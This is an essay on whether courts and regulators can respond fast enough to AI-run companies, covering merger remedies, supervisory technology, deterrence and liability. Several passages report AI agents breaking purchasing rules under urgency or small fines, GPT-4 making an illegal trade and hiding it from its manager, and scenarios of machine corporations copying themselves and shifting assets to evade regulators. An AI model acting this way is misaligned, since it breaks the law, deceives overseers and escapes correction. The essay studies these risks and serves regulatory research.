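Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, bought the cancer-test developer Grail in August 2021, in a deal worth about $8 billion. Regulators feared that the deal would put Grail's competitors at a disadvantage, since they relied on Illumina's machines. The European Commission was still reviewing the deal when Illumina closed it. The Commission prohibited the purchase in September 2022, later fined Illumina €432 million for closing early, and in October 2023 ordered it to give Grail up.

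The FTC had issued its own order that April. In December, an American appeals court found substantial evidence for the FTC's case but sent the case back because the agency had applied the wrong legal standard to part of it. Two days later, Illumina announced that it would give up Grail, which became independent again in June 2024, 34 months after the purchase.

That September, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had never had jurisdiction. Grail had no sales in Europe, and the countries that had asked the Commission to review the deal could not have reviewed it under their own laws. The Commission withdrew its decisions and the fine, but the two companies stayed separate, which shows that a mistaken order to unwind a deal can be as hard to reverse as the deal itself.

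Separating Grail was fairly easy because the Commission had made Illumina run it as a separate business during the review. An AI-run buyer that wasn't under such an order might combine the two companies' software and customer data within days. Its AI systems could help separate them later, but by then each company might know the other's secrets.

Factories are easier to tell apart, but selling one can take longer. In October 2012 the door manufacturer JELD-WEN bought a competitor, which left only two American suppliers of the moulded facings for interior doors. The Justice Department had reviewed the deal and allowed it. Steves and Sons, a customer, sued in June 2016 and won a jury trial. In October 2018 the judge ordered JELD-WEN to sell a Pennsylvania factory it had acquired in the deal, and an appeals court upheld the order in February 2021. JELD-WEN completed the sale in January 2025,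 more than 12 years after the purchase and almost four years after the appeals court ruled, so faster judges would have removed only part of the delay.

How often such sales restore competition depends on what the company sells and when. In 2017 the FTC published a study of its merger remedies from 2006 to 2012. It judged that more than 80% of the 50 orders it examined most closely had maintained or restored competition. Every sale of a complete business succeeded, while sales of selected assets in mergers that had not yet closed succeeded about 70% of the time. The FTC was evaluating its own remedies, and most of them were agreed before the companies merged.

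The record for completed mergers looks worse. In 1969, the economist Kenneth Elzinga studied 39 American merger cases from the years before companies had to give notice of a merger and wait before completing it. He found that most of the remedies had failed or fallen short. By the time the government won, the business it wanted to restore had often changed too much to be restored. His evidence is old, but it comes from the situation premise 4 describes, in which the legal response comes after companies have already acted.

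A sale can also fail because the buyer is too weak. When the supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway merged in 2015, they had to sell stores to preserve competition. Haggen, a chain with 18 stores, bought 146 of them and filed for bankruptcy within the year. Albertsons bought some of the stores back.

### Cancelling trades within hours

Stock exchanges can undo transactions much faster. On the evening of the Flash Crash, they agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60% away from those securities' prices shortly before.

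The exchanges could cancel the trades because each one was an entry in their records, and they knew the brokers on both sides. American share trades then took three days to settle, so the money and shares had not yet changed hands. Every broker had also accepted rules that let the exchanges cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, so nobody had to prove fraud or insolvency.

But in May 2010 those rules left the exchanges a lot of discretion, and they chose the 60% limit after the crash. Someone who had bought a share at 59% below its earlier price could therefore keep it, but not someone who had bought at 61% below. A trader who had bought shares for a penny and resold them at half their usual price could have the purchase cancelled and still have to deliver the shares. In September the SEC approved more precise limits.

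Those limits made the outcome more predictable but less generous to firms that traded by mistake. After Knight Capital's software failed in August 2012, the exchanges cancelled its trades in only six stocks, because prices in the others had not moved far enough to qualify. Knight had to bear most of the loss, even though the orders were clearly unintended.

Faster payment systems leave less time for this kind of correction. If an AI-run bank sends money by mistake through FedNow, the payment is final almost at once, and the bank has to ask the recipient to return it.

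### Whether complete records would help

An AI-run firm could keep a record of everything its systems do. In the case of the five affiliates, the injured customer's lawyer could then trace the brand from the retailer to Company E in minutes and see what the retailer owned and owed that Tuesday. Without such records, accountants might spend months working out whether the retailer was insolvent.

The records might also help to prove intent. A human owner would probably not write down that a sale was meant to keep the brand away from injured customers, but an AI agent might say so plainly while comparing possible structures. It is unclear how a court would treat such a note if no human had read it, or whether an AI agent's purpose would count as the company's intent. The customer could avoid both questions by relying on the low price and the insolvency.

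Better records would not have done much to shorten the talc dispute. The appeals court could already list every step J&J took on October 12, 2021, and the two sides were arguing over whether a company with that much money behind it could use bankruptcy. Better records also would not let a court take a brand back from a good-faith buyer. If the retailer's brand had changed hands 100 times and ten lenders had accepted it as collateral, a judge could identify all ten from a log but might still have to decide what each of them knew.

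The firm could also alter or delete its own log, unless the law required it to leave copies with someone else. Even Delaware's draft law on AI companies would require records to be kept for only two years, while creditors usually have four years to sue. An owner who moved assets on the last day of a test could therefore delete the evidence halfway through that four-year period.

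## Regulators that use automation and AI

An AI-run firm that logs every decision will produce far more records than officials can read, so regulators will need software to check them. This software, known as *supervisory technology*, collects data, detects breaches and sometimes acts on them, and it increasingly uses AI. If it makes regulators much faster, it will weaken premise 3, that legal institutions cannot respond in time.

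### Which parts of a case software can shorten

| Part of response time | What software can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Collect data continuously and flag unusual patterns | Find out whether a flagged pattern is illegal |
| Decision | Rank cases, search evidence and draft documents | Hear the firm's side and decide |
| Enforcement | Block a payment or issue a penalty notice | Handle appeals and pursue firms that resist |

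A regulator that relies on quarterly reports may be looking at figures three months old. By 2017 the National Bank of Rwanda had a system that copied data from banks' computers every day and from mobile-money companies' computers every 15 minutes. In a trial covering nine departments, French tax officials used AI to search aerial photographs for undeclared swimming pools. By August 2022 they had found more than 20,000, worth about €10 million in extra tax.

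Software can also process complaints from the public. *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers* (Wellington and Resch, 2025) describes a prototype for a central bank in the Middle East. The prototype reads complaints in Arabic or English, including handwritten ones, and turns each into a short summary and a structured record within seconds. The bank was still exploring how to use it.

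Suppose a case takes 36 months: 12 to detect the breach, 18 to investigate and decide, and 6 to enforce the decision. If software cuts detection to a day and halves the second stage, the case takes about 15 months. A firm that makes a decision every six hours could still make about 1,800 decisions in that time, down from 4,400. To shorten the case much further, the regulator would have to shorten the hearings and appeals too.

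### Pilots and routine use

Survey estimates of how many regulators use AI vary widely. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) puts the share of financial supervisors using it at about three-quarters, up from a quarter the year before, but only 35 institutions answered. Their most common use was summarizing documents. S&P Global reports that 2% of supervisors have deployed generative AI widely, compared with 30% of financial institutions. A supervisor whose staff summarize reports with a chatbot would count in the first survey but probably not in the second.

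*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) has the most useful figures because it separates pilots from full deployment. Of 130 regulators, 81% were still piloting AI, exploring it or barely using it. The table gives the results for some of their tasks.

| Task | Fully deployed | In pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance and detecting misconduct | 9% | 22% |
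| Supervision against money laundering | 10% | 17% |
| Handling complaints | 8% | 13% |
| Collecting evidence | 6% | 10% |
| Drafting rules (only 23 regulators) | 4% | 9% |

These figures measure adoption, not how much sooner regulators catch offenders. Old computer systems may limit the benefit. BIS's *High expectation but low integration* (2026) found that almost half of the supervisors it surveyed still had fragmented systems. If one system holds complaints about a bank and another holds its accounts, an AI tool connected to only one will miss patterns that involve both.

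Investigations by Britain's FCA have been slow. In June 2026 its chief executive said it was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" that would help it look for market abuse in a billion rows of data a day (PYMNTS, *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*, 2026). In October it was still only considering using AI to help review cases (EconoTimes, *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*, 2026). The FCA regulates about 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise another 60,000 businesses for money laundering, so it may use much of the time AI saves to cover more firms rather than to close individual cases faster.

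Regulators outside finance also use automated detection. Idowu and colleagues describe electricity regulators that routinely test bids and prices for signs of collusion, such as prices that bunch together or several generators holding back capacity at once. In public procurement, researchers have trained software on past cartel cases to tell rigged tenders from competitive ones, and models trained in one country have worked in others. Electricity and procurement suit this method because every bid goes to a central body, whereas nobody collects private contracts like the furniture retailer's.

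Regulators also know little about how the firms they supervise use AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that only 24% of regulators collected data on this, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. Just 5% tracked whether firms' AI systems were making markets move together.

### Faster laws and faster judgments

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that a new office would use AI to suggest changes to its laws and issue legislation up to 70% faster. *AI-Generated Law*, a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, replied a month later that drafting rarely holds up a law. Bargaining over the content and agreeing on it take much longer, even in a monarchy where only a few people have a say. ChatGPT wrote an ordinance on water meters that the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously adopted in 2023, but the subject was probably not controversial.

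Congress spent decades disagreeing about steamboat and railway laws, which supports Schneier's reply. The reply is less convincing for regulatory agencies, which have to analyse evidence and answer public comments before they finish a rule. AI could shorten that work, and Kolt cites reports that the US Department of Transportation plans to use AI to write regulations. But companies could use AI to submit far more comments, each of which the agency would have to consider.

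AI could speed up lawmaking and also make laws longer. Schneier on Security warns that AI could write rules for thousands of special cases, making it easier for lobbyists to hide loopholes. Opponents could use AI to look for the loopholes, but they would need time to do it before the vote.

In courts, AI has greatly sped up individual steps. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court has said that Victor, its software for sorting appeals, could do in five seconds what took staff 44 minutes. Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. The AI drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing. Both sides must agree to use the service, so it would not help customers suing a retailer that wanted to delay.

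Experiments on AI judges have had mixed results. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to American federal judges. The judges were swayed by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the model followed precedent. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, found that small changes in the wording of a question could change how models read legal texts. GPT-4o is far behind current models, and a newer one might be more consistent. But a more consistent model would still leave open whether a judge should sometimes take sympathy into account.

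AI could also give courts more work. *Why AI Won't Revolutionize Law (At Least Not Yet)* (Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a lawsuit can become an arms race, because what each side needs to file depends on what the other files. If AI lets lawyers write a motion in a tenth of the time and each side files ten times as many, the lawyers save no time and the judge has ten times as many motions to decide. Judges can limit the number and length of filings, as they already do with briefs.

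The evidence that AI adds work to court cases is stronger than the evidence that it increases their number. The researcher Damien Charlotin has collected more than 1,000 cases worldwide in which a court dealt with material that AI had made up, often citations to rulings that do not exist. Somebody had to check each of those citations. It is harder to say how many people sued only because AI made it cheap, since court statistics don't record how someone wrote a complaint. Courts have made the same mistakes. In October 2025 two American federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft rulings that the judges later withdrew because of errors.

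### A design for enforcing rules in milliseconds

Regulators could avoid many of these delays if software blocked illegal acts as they happened. In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) propose such a system for companies that use AI. They cite an attack in which an intruder spread from one computer to another in 27 seconds, too fast for a person to read an alert and cut off access.

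Their system would sit between a company's AI agents and everything the agents can reach, such as databases, payment tools and outside websites. Each time an agent tried to do something, the system would go through four steps:

1. *Intercept.* It records which agent is acting, what data the agent is sending and where.
2. *Classify.* It checks for sensitive data, false statements, unusual behaviour and actions outside the agent's permitted scope, all at the same time.
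3. *Enforce.* It allows the action, changes it (for example by removing personal data), blocks it or holds it for a person to review.
4. *Record.* It adds the decision to a log in which each entry contains a code calculated from the one before, so that later changes are easy to detect.

The system is meant to handle an ordinary action in less than a tenth of a second. That figure is an estimate based on similar software for web traffic, because nobody has built the system. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi tested the design only by working through how it would have handled three real incidents. This shows that the design includes a way to address each problem, but not how often it would miss a harmful act or block a harmless one.

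The furniture retailer is a harder test. Suppose a rule bars the firm from selling major assets for much less than they are worth while customers are suing it. An agent then tries to sell the brand to an affiliate for $1 million, though it is worth far more. The system has the price and the buyer's identity immediately, but it also needs an estimate of the brand's value. It would probably have to hold the sale for a person to review. The firm could use fewer reviewers by holding only large transfers.

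The company would also run the system and write its rules, so an owner who wanted to hide assets could permit the sale. To protect creditors, a regulator would have to set some of the rules and keep a copy of the log outside the company. The linked codes would show whether an entry in that copy had been deleted, but not whether the company had made a sale through an agent it never connected to the system.

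Kolt considers a more distant possibility, in which AI agents working for the government decide which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. These agents could also write rules that change in real time. A firm might then be unable to find out what the law was when it acted. Kolt argues that this would make such rules an exercise of arbitrary power and not really law.

### Hearings, errors and evasion

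Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan let a computer system called MiDAS decide who had cheated on unemployment benefits. The system sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked and could find them guilty of fraud if they didn't reply. The state then took money from their wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed 22,427 of these automated decisions and found no fraud in 93% of them.

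The US Constitution generally requires the government to give people and companies notice and a chance to respond before it takes their property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court said that the procedure required depends on how much the person could lose, how likely a mistake is, how much another safeguard would help and what that safeguard would cost the government. Under this test, a regulator could probably hold an AI-run bank's suspicious payment for a day and give the bank a hearing afterwards, but a large fine that software imposed without any hearing would probably be unlawful. The right to a hearing need not always cause long delays, because a firm whose AI systems can answer an accusation within minutes needs less notice than a person who has to find a lawyer.

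When breaches are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly legal activity. Suppose 100 of a million payments are illegal, and a detector catches 99% of those but also flags 0.1% of the legal ones. It would flag 99 illegal payments and about 1,000 legal ones. Investigators who used the flags as leads would have about 1,100 payments to check instead of a million. But if the detector seized the money automatically, about ten of every eleven seizures would be wrong. Automatic enforcement therefore works best for measures that are brief and easy to reverse.

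Detectors also depend on data that regulated firms often supply. An AI-run firm could report false figures that agree with one another. Regulators can compare a firm's reports with those of its bank, customers and suppliers, which are harder to falsify all at once. But they need the legal power to demand that data, and software to combine it.

A firm can also change its behaviour to evade the detector. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test and run cleanly until it was over. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the excess by measuring emissions while the cars were being driven, and the company admitted the deception in September 2015. An AI-run firm could try thousands of small variations to learn what a regulator's software flags. Regulators can respond by keeping their methods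 secret, changing them often and choosing some firms to inspect at random, since a firm can't lower its odds of a random inspection by changing its conduct.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that supervising AI agents takes expensive expertise that governments struggle to provide, and that the checks in the EU's AI Act are too infrequent. Regulators in poorer countries are further behind. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 31% of regulators in advanced economies were expanding their use of AI beyond pilots, compared with 9% elsewhere. Regulators can charge fees to the firms they supervise, as the FCA already does, and make those firms produce evidence of their own compliance. They therefore don't need to match the firms' combined budgets, but they still need enough experts to judge that evidence.

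Automation can also displace human judgment, a loss that is hard to measure. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who took part in the discussion with Rozenshtein and Curl, argues that judges often make law, and that people should be the ones to decide what kind of world we want. Kolt warns that "perfect enforcement", in which AI catches and punishes every minor breach, would leave no room for civil disobedience and could punish people before they had a chance to challenge a bad law in court. If software had stopped Uber's first unlicensed ride in each city, passengers would never have been able to compare Uber with taxis.

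A legislature could keep some discretion in enforcement by letting software detect every breach while an official decides which ones to punish. The official's review might take days or weeks, which would be acceptable for an unlicensed taxi ride but not for a bank sending its deposits abroad.

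## Whether punishment after the fact still deters

Expecting a fine can deter a firm from misconduct even if the fine would come years later. This is the strongest objection to the argument from speed. Courts and regulators were already dozens of moves behind firms run by people, so much of their control probably came from managers avoiding penalties they expected. According to the second half of premise 4, AI-run organizations will not respond this way.

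### What a late penalty is worth today

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker modelled offenders as people who compare the gain from an offence with the penalty they can expect, which is its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Delay shrinks the penalty in today's money, because the offender can use the money in the meantime. Let *p* be the chance of a penalty, *F* its size, *T* the number of years until it arrives and *r* the yearly rate at which the firm discounts the future. The penalty deters the act if

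*p* × *F* ÷ (1 + *r*)<sup>*T*</sup> > gain

Suppose an AI-run lender could earn $10 million from an illegal fee, with a 50% chance of a $40 million fine in five years. If it discounts the future at 10% a year, the expected fine is worth about $12.4 million today, so charging the fee loses money on average. At 30%, the expected fine is worth only about $5.4 million, so the fee is profitable on average. The break-even discount rate is about 15%.

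The lender or its money may also disappear before the fine arrives. If the chance of this is *q* each year, the expected penalty is multiplied by (1 − *q*)<sup>*T*</sup>. At a 10% discount rate, a *q* of just over 4% makes the fee profitable.

| Discount rate | Yearly chance that the money is gone | Expected penalty, fine after 5 years | Expected penalty, fine after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | $12.4 million | $18.2 million |
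| 30% | 0% | $5.4 million | $15.4 million |
| 10% | 5% | $9.6 million | $17.3 million |
| 10% | 20% | $4.1 million | $14.5 million |
| 30% | 20% | $1.8 million | $12.3 million |

A fine after one year would deter the lender in every row, even though a lender that decides every six hours makes about 1,460 decisions in that time. The law can therefore be far slower than the firm and still deter it. But a fine after five years would deter only a patient firm whose money is likely to stay where a court can reach it.

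The formula does not include how quickly the firm makes decisions. A firm's discount rate depends on what else it could earn with the money and how long it expects to exist, and deciding faster need not change either. An AI-run firm might even be more patient than one run by a human chief executive, who may retire before the fine arrives.

Speed does matter when a firm is judgment-proof, because the part of a penalty that it cannot pay does not deter it. Suppose the lender has $40 million and passes its profits on to its owner. Each violation earns $100,000 and carries a $400,000 fine, with the same odds and delay as before. A single violation is not worth committing, because its expected penalty is about $124,000. But the court can collect at most $40 million, so the total expected penalty never exceeds about $12.4 million. By the 125th violation, the lender has earned more than that. It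 would get there in 31 days if it committed a violation every six hours. At one every 30 days, it would need ten years, and someone would probably stop it first.

A bigger fine cannot deter the lender if it owns only $15 million. Even an immediate fine of any size would have an expected cost of at most $7.5 million, less than the $10 million the fee would bring in.

In a 1984 article, the economist Steven Shavell identified four conditions that favour making firms liable for harm afterwards over regulating them in advance: firms understand their risks better than regulators do, they can pay for the harm, victims are likely to sue, and checking every firm beforehand would be expensive. An AI-run firm that changes its products every week is hard for an outsider to understand and expensive to check, which favours liability. If it can also empty its accounts in an afternoon, or if its victims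 cannot work out who harmed them, the case for regulation is stronger. Shavell concluded that society usually needs both liability and regulation.

### Swift and slow punishment of people

Some of the best evidence on delay comes from speed cameras near Prague. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, followed more than a million cars over several years. They compared cars driving just above and just below the speed that triggers a ticket, and the same cars before and after a ticket. A ticket cut speeding by a third and repeat offences by 70%, while a higher fine added little.

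The two economists then tested whether it mattered how soon the ticket came. When the cameras were new, administrative problems had delayed some tickets by up to three months. Later, the economists had the authorities process tickets quickly or slowly at random. *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (2024) reports that delays of four weeks or more cut the rate of timely payment by 7 to 9%. But Dušek and Traxler found no robust effect on later speeding, although the experts they had surveyed expected one. In an early analysis from 2017, they had found that tickets were more than twice as effective when they arrived within a month. The later result is more convincing because it includes random assignment.

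Quick tickets still had a large benefit. Drivers slow down once they get a ticket, so a driver whose ticket comes three months late keeps speeding as usual for three more months. An AI-run firm that acts every six hours would make about 360 decisions in that time. Late punishment might change the firm's behaviour as much as quick punishment would, but still come after most of the harm.

Trials with people on probation suggest the same. A programme in Hawaii sent people to jail for a few days as soon as they failed a drug test or missed an appointment. In a randomized trial published in 2009, 21% of its participants were arrested again within a year, compared with 47% of people on ordinary probation. However, a larger trial in four other states, published in 2016, found no significant difference in arrests.

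Neither kind of study is much evidence about a fine that takes five years to arrive. The speeding tickets came within months and cost drivers relatively little, so discounting the fines for delay would hardly have changed their value.

### Punishment of companies

Companies respond to penalties, including those imposed on other companies. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation for strictness, since the other mills improved about as much as the one that was fined.

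Publicizing penalties can have a similar effect. From 2009 the federal workplace safety agency issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cut-off, usually $40,000. Johnson (2020) compared cases just above and just below the cut-off. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement.

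In a systematic review, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016) found that laws and punishments on their own had little consistent effect on corporate offending, while combinations of measures, such as inspections and penalties together, worked better. None of these studies compares fast penalties with slow ones, so estimates of how much delay weakens corporate deterrence still rest mostly on theory.

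People also ran all the companies. A mill manager may worry about reputation, embarrassment or losing a job, which the formula leaves out. If such worries explain much of the effect, the findings may not carry over to a firm run by AI systems that have no careers to protect.

### Experiments with AI agents

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. An employee asked for toner cartridges, and a state environmental rule covered purchases above $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the right environmental certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and what the prompt said about fines, and ran each combination 25 times. Overall, the models chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time.

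The table shows results for three of the models when the prompt said that the state "requires" certified suppliers. In the small-fine condition, an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, the amount a buyer would save by breaking the rule.

| Model | No fine mentioned | Small fine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |

Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100% compliance when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Becker's model predicts this response to the size of the penalty, but it does not explain why Gemini also complied perfectly when nobody mentioned a fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as the price of being late. The researchers recommend leaving the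 size of the fine out of the prompt for models like Gemini, but an AI-run firm that can read the statute would find it anyway.

News of another company's punishment also made AI agents more likely to comply. Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time when its prompt described a weak penalty, and 92% of the time when the prompt added that another company had been caught and fined. The safety agency's press releases had a similar effect. A firm could pass such news to all its agents at once.

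Deadlines had the opposite effect. With a neutrally worded rule and a small fine, an urgent request reduced compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models. An explicit instruction to obey the law regardless of what users wanted fully restored compliance in only one of them. If an AI-run firm treats most of its work as urgent, its agents may break rules they would otherwise follow.

In the Okamoto experiment, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it was about to break in 96% of more than 6,700 violations, so an investigator with the firm's logs could have proved most of them easily. Models may be less open when more is at stake. In an earlier experiment that Okamoto and colleagues describe, GPT-4 acted as a stock trader under pressure to perform, made an illegal trade on inside information and hid its reasons from its manager.

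The study had twelve models buy toner, and most of them were small or free to download, so it is a limited guide to the systems that might run a company. The more useful result is that the models differed widely, which means a regulator could not assume that a penalty that deters one AI-run firm will deter another.

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, looked at what happens after a punishment. They put ten agents, all using a Grok model, in a simulated town where they could work, vote, steal, punch and burn down buildings. In some runs a report of a crime needed support from witnesses, and in others it was checked against a signed record of every action. When agents could report crimes from anywhere, the signed record proved 92% of reports and witnesses proved 42%. The runs with the signed record had 118 crimes in total, compared with 154 in the runs with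 witnesses.

Punished agents usually offended again, after a median of one hour of game time. But 54 of the 57 punishments went to one agent, Anchor, whose instructions included "manufacture productive conflict". It treated reports against it as more of the conflict it wanted. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes in the runs with witnesses and 11 in the runs with certain proof. That is some sign of deterrence, although the agents in the second set of runs had also read in their prompts that a reported crime is always proven.

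The punishments were also too weak to deter a rational offender. Hyland-Wood and colleagues roughly estimate that an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, and a proven report lost the offender 210. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points when proof was certain and about 34 when it depended on witnesses, both less than the gain. The experiment therefore does not show that AI agents would ignore a penalty that outweighed the gain.

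It does show that a penalty has to threaten something the agent is trying to achieve. The record system also blocked every crime when the researchers used it for prevention. Two of them designed the system they were testing, but they published their plans and data in advance or alongside the results, which limits the potential for bias.

### Machine corporations

An AI-run firm could escape fines even if they threatened its goals. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) warn in *The Rights Monster* about "machine corporations", companies that have legal rights but no human in control. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI personhood. Hoel writes in a separate summary that an AI that runs a company inherits the company's rights.

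In the main scenario of *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026), thousands of machine corporations register in the Marshall Islands, which already recognizes organizations run partly by code, and do business in America and Europe. When a regulator goes after one of them, the group files court challenges, moves its assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. The machine corporations break the law whenever the expected profit is greater than the expected fine, whereas the people running a competing company also have to consider prison.

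All three features weaken deterrence in the formula. Having many near-identical companies makes it harder to identify the offender, which lowers *p*. Moving assets raises *q*. Having no one to imprison removes part of *F*.

The scenario is still some way from existing practice. ECGI's *Personhood for AI Coming to a Jurisdiction Near You* notes that most organizations of the Marshall Islands kind run on simple, passive code rather than AI. A company created by copying the software would also start with no cash, customers or bank account, and if a sister company gave it assets for nothing, creditors could often pursue those assets as a fraudulent transfer. However, the copies would keep the group's skills and could restart the scheme under a clean name as soon as they got a bank account.

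There is little evidence that the threat of prison keeps companies honest. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins calls the threat "a meaningful deterrent" that an AI corporation would remove, but doesn't measure its effect. Prosecutors often don't charge individuals. The law professor Brandon Garrett examined 306 American cases from 2001 to 2014 in which companies avoided conviction by making a deal with prosecutors, and found that only about a third led to charges against officers or employees. The threat of prison may still deter a manager who is considering blatant fraud, so losing it would probably do some harm.

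The more immediate danger is a human who uses an AI-run company as a shield. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, suggests that a firm could set up an AI entity, let it take risks that the firm would not take in its own name, and allow it to fail when things go wrong. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) similarly argues that if a self-driving car were its own legal person but owned nothing, an award of damages against it would be "an empty formality". People already use ordinary companies as shields, but AI would let them do so without finding anyone willing to run the company.

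### Companies with something to lose

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They want the law to create an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that humans own and AI systems run. It would hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name.

Their argument starts with the difficulty of identifying which AI made a decision. They imagine an AI assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a homeowner's internet connection. The copies consult other companies' agents, and three months later the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's Wi-Fi. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the plan. The law could punish the homeowner, who knew almost nothing, but not whichever AI made the decision.

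An A-corp would deal with this through a digital certificate. No agent could make a contract or spend money in the company's name without it, so every valid act could be traced to one company and its human owners. An AI manager could give other agents limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to a set amount.

Deterrence would come from the company's need for resources. An AI cannot pursue any goal without computing power, which costs money. A manager that wanted to keep the company's money would share control only with agents that had the same goals, and would avoid harmful acts that could lead to large damages. Companies that chose their agents badly would lose money and eventually fail. Arbel and colleagues think the surviving companies would respond to liability even if none of their AI systems cared about the law.

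This account assumes that an agent's goals outlast the legal delay. An agent that will cease to exist when it finishes a task on Friday has no reason to fear a judgment in five years. Even a long-lived manager may gamble if its company is nearly broke and has little left to lose. Selection also takes time, and companies that fail in the meantime may injure people who then cannot collect damages.

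Hoel and Aguirre describe a firm that compares profits with fines, which implies that a large enough fine would deter it if someone could collect the money. The two sides therefore disagree less about how an AI would behave than about whether its assets would stay where they could be collected. Arbel and colleagues' A-corps are credible targets for punishment only if the law also stops them from paying out all their assets to their owners or moving those assets abroad.

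### Making somebody answer for the harm

Courts have so far treated AI as a tool of whoever uses it. When Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, expects courts to move towards making firms pay for whatever their AI agents do, even when nobody intended or foresaw the harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) finds American courts converging on the view that AI companies bear meaningful responsibility for their systems.

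Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm on its own. This could help someone injured by an AI-run company that has too little money to pay damages, because a wealthier developer cannot use that defence either. But the injured person still has to prove the rest of the case, and the developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen what the company did with its model. AB 316 also does not change limited liability, so the company's owner may owe nothing.

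Hoel and Aguirre would go further and require each company to name a person who actually controls it and answers for its conduct. That would bring back the threat of personal punishment. They admit they do not know how to stop people from taking money to be the accountable human. The directors of the furniture retailer, who sign whatever its AI systems propose, already come close to this. A regulator could demand evidence that the person is able to stop the systems and sometimes does. But a person who checks every decision would slow the firm down, so its owner would prefer one who checks very little.

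Registration could make it easier to find the right defendant. Hoel and Aguirre propose a national registry that gives each AI agent something like a licence plate and names its human supervisor. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues for registering both autonomous agents and the most advanced AI models. Hadfield would penalize businesses that buy a model without checking its registration, much as banks must check that a company exists before opening an account. A government could then quickly cut a dangerous model off from lawful buyers by suspending its registration. If similar rules covered agents, the threat of suspension could deter an AI-run firm that had little cash but needed to keep trading. A suspension could also come long before a fine, but it would carry the same risks of error as an emergency order.

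A minimum capital requirement directly affects *q*. If the lender had to keep $40 million in an account that it could not empty, the last rows of the table would no longer apply to that money. Delaware's draft law includes such a requirement but leaves the amount open. But an honest lender that could earn 10% elsewhere would give up as much as $4 million a year on the deposit, and the deposit would only cover losses up to the amount set aside.

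Texas offers evidence that rules of this kind can change behaviour. The state began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds to pay for cleaning up their wells if they went bankrupt. Boomhower (2019) found that small producers then did substantially less environmental damage and produced less, while most large producers carried on as before. This is what we would expect if the small firms had been counting on bankruptcy to avoid paying for the damage.

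Compulsory insurance spreads the cost and can make a distant penalty immediate. If the lender's insurer noticed the illegal fee, it could raise the premium this year instead of waiting five years for a court. Insurers have filled this role before. In 1866, fourteen years after Congress passed its effective steamboat law, a company in Hartford, Connecticut, began selling boiler insurance with regular inspections.

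Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else pays. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that American laws requiring car insurance led to more traffic deaths, apparently for this reason. An insurer can limit the problem by watching its customers closely and refusing to cover deliberate lawbreaking, though that refusal leaves the victims with nothing to collect. An insurer of AI-run organizations would also have little history to use in pricing the risk. Its inspections could go out of date much faster than inspections of boilers did, because an AI-run lender could replace the systems that make its decisions the day after the inspector left.
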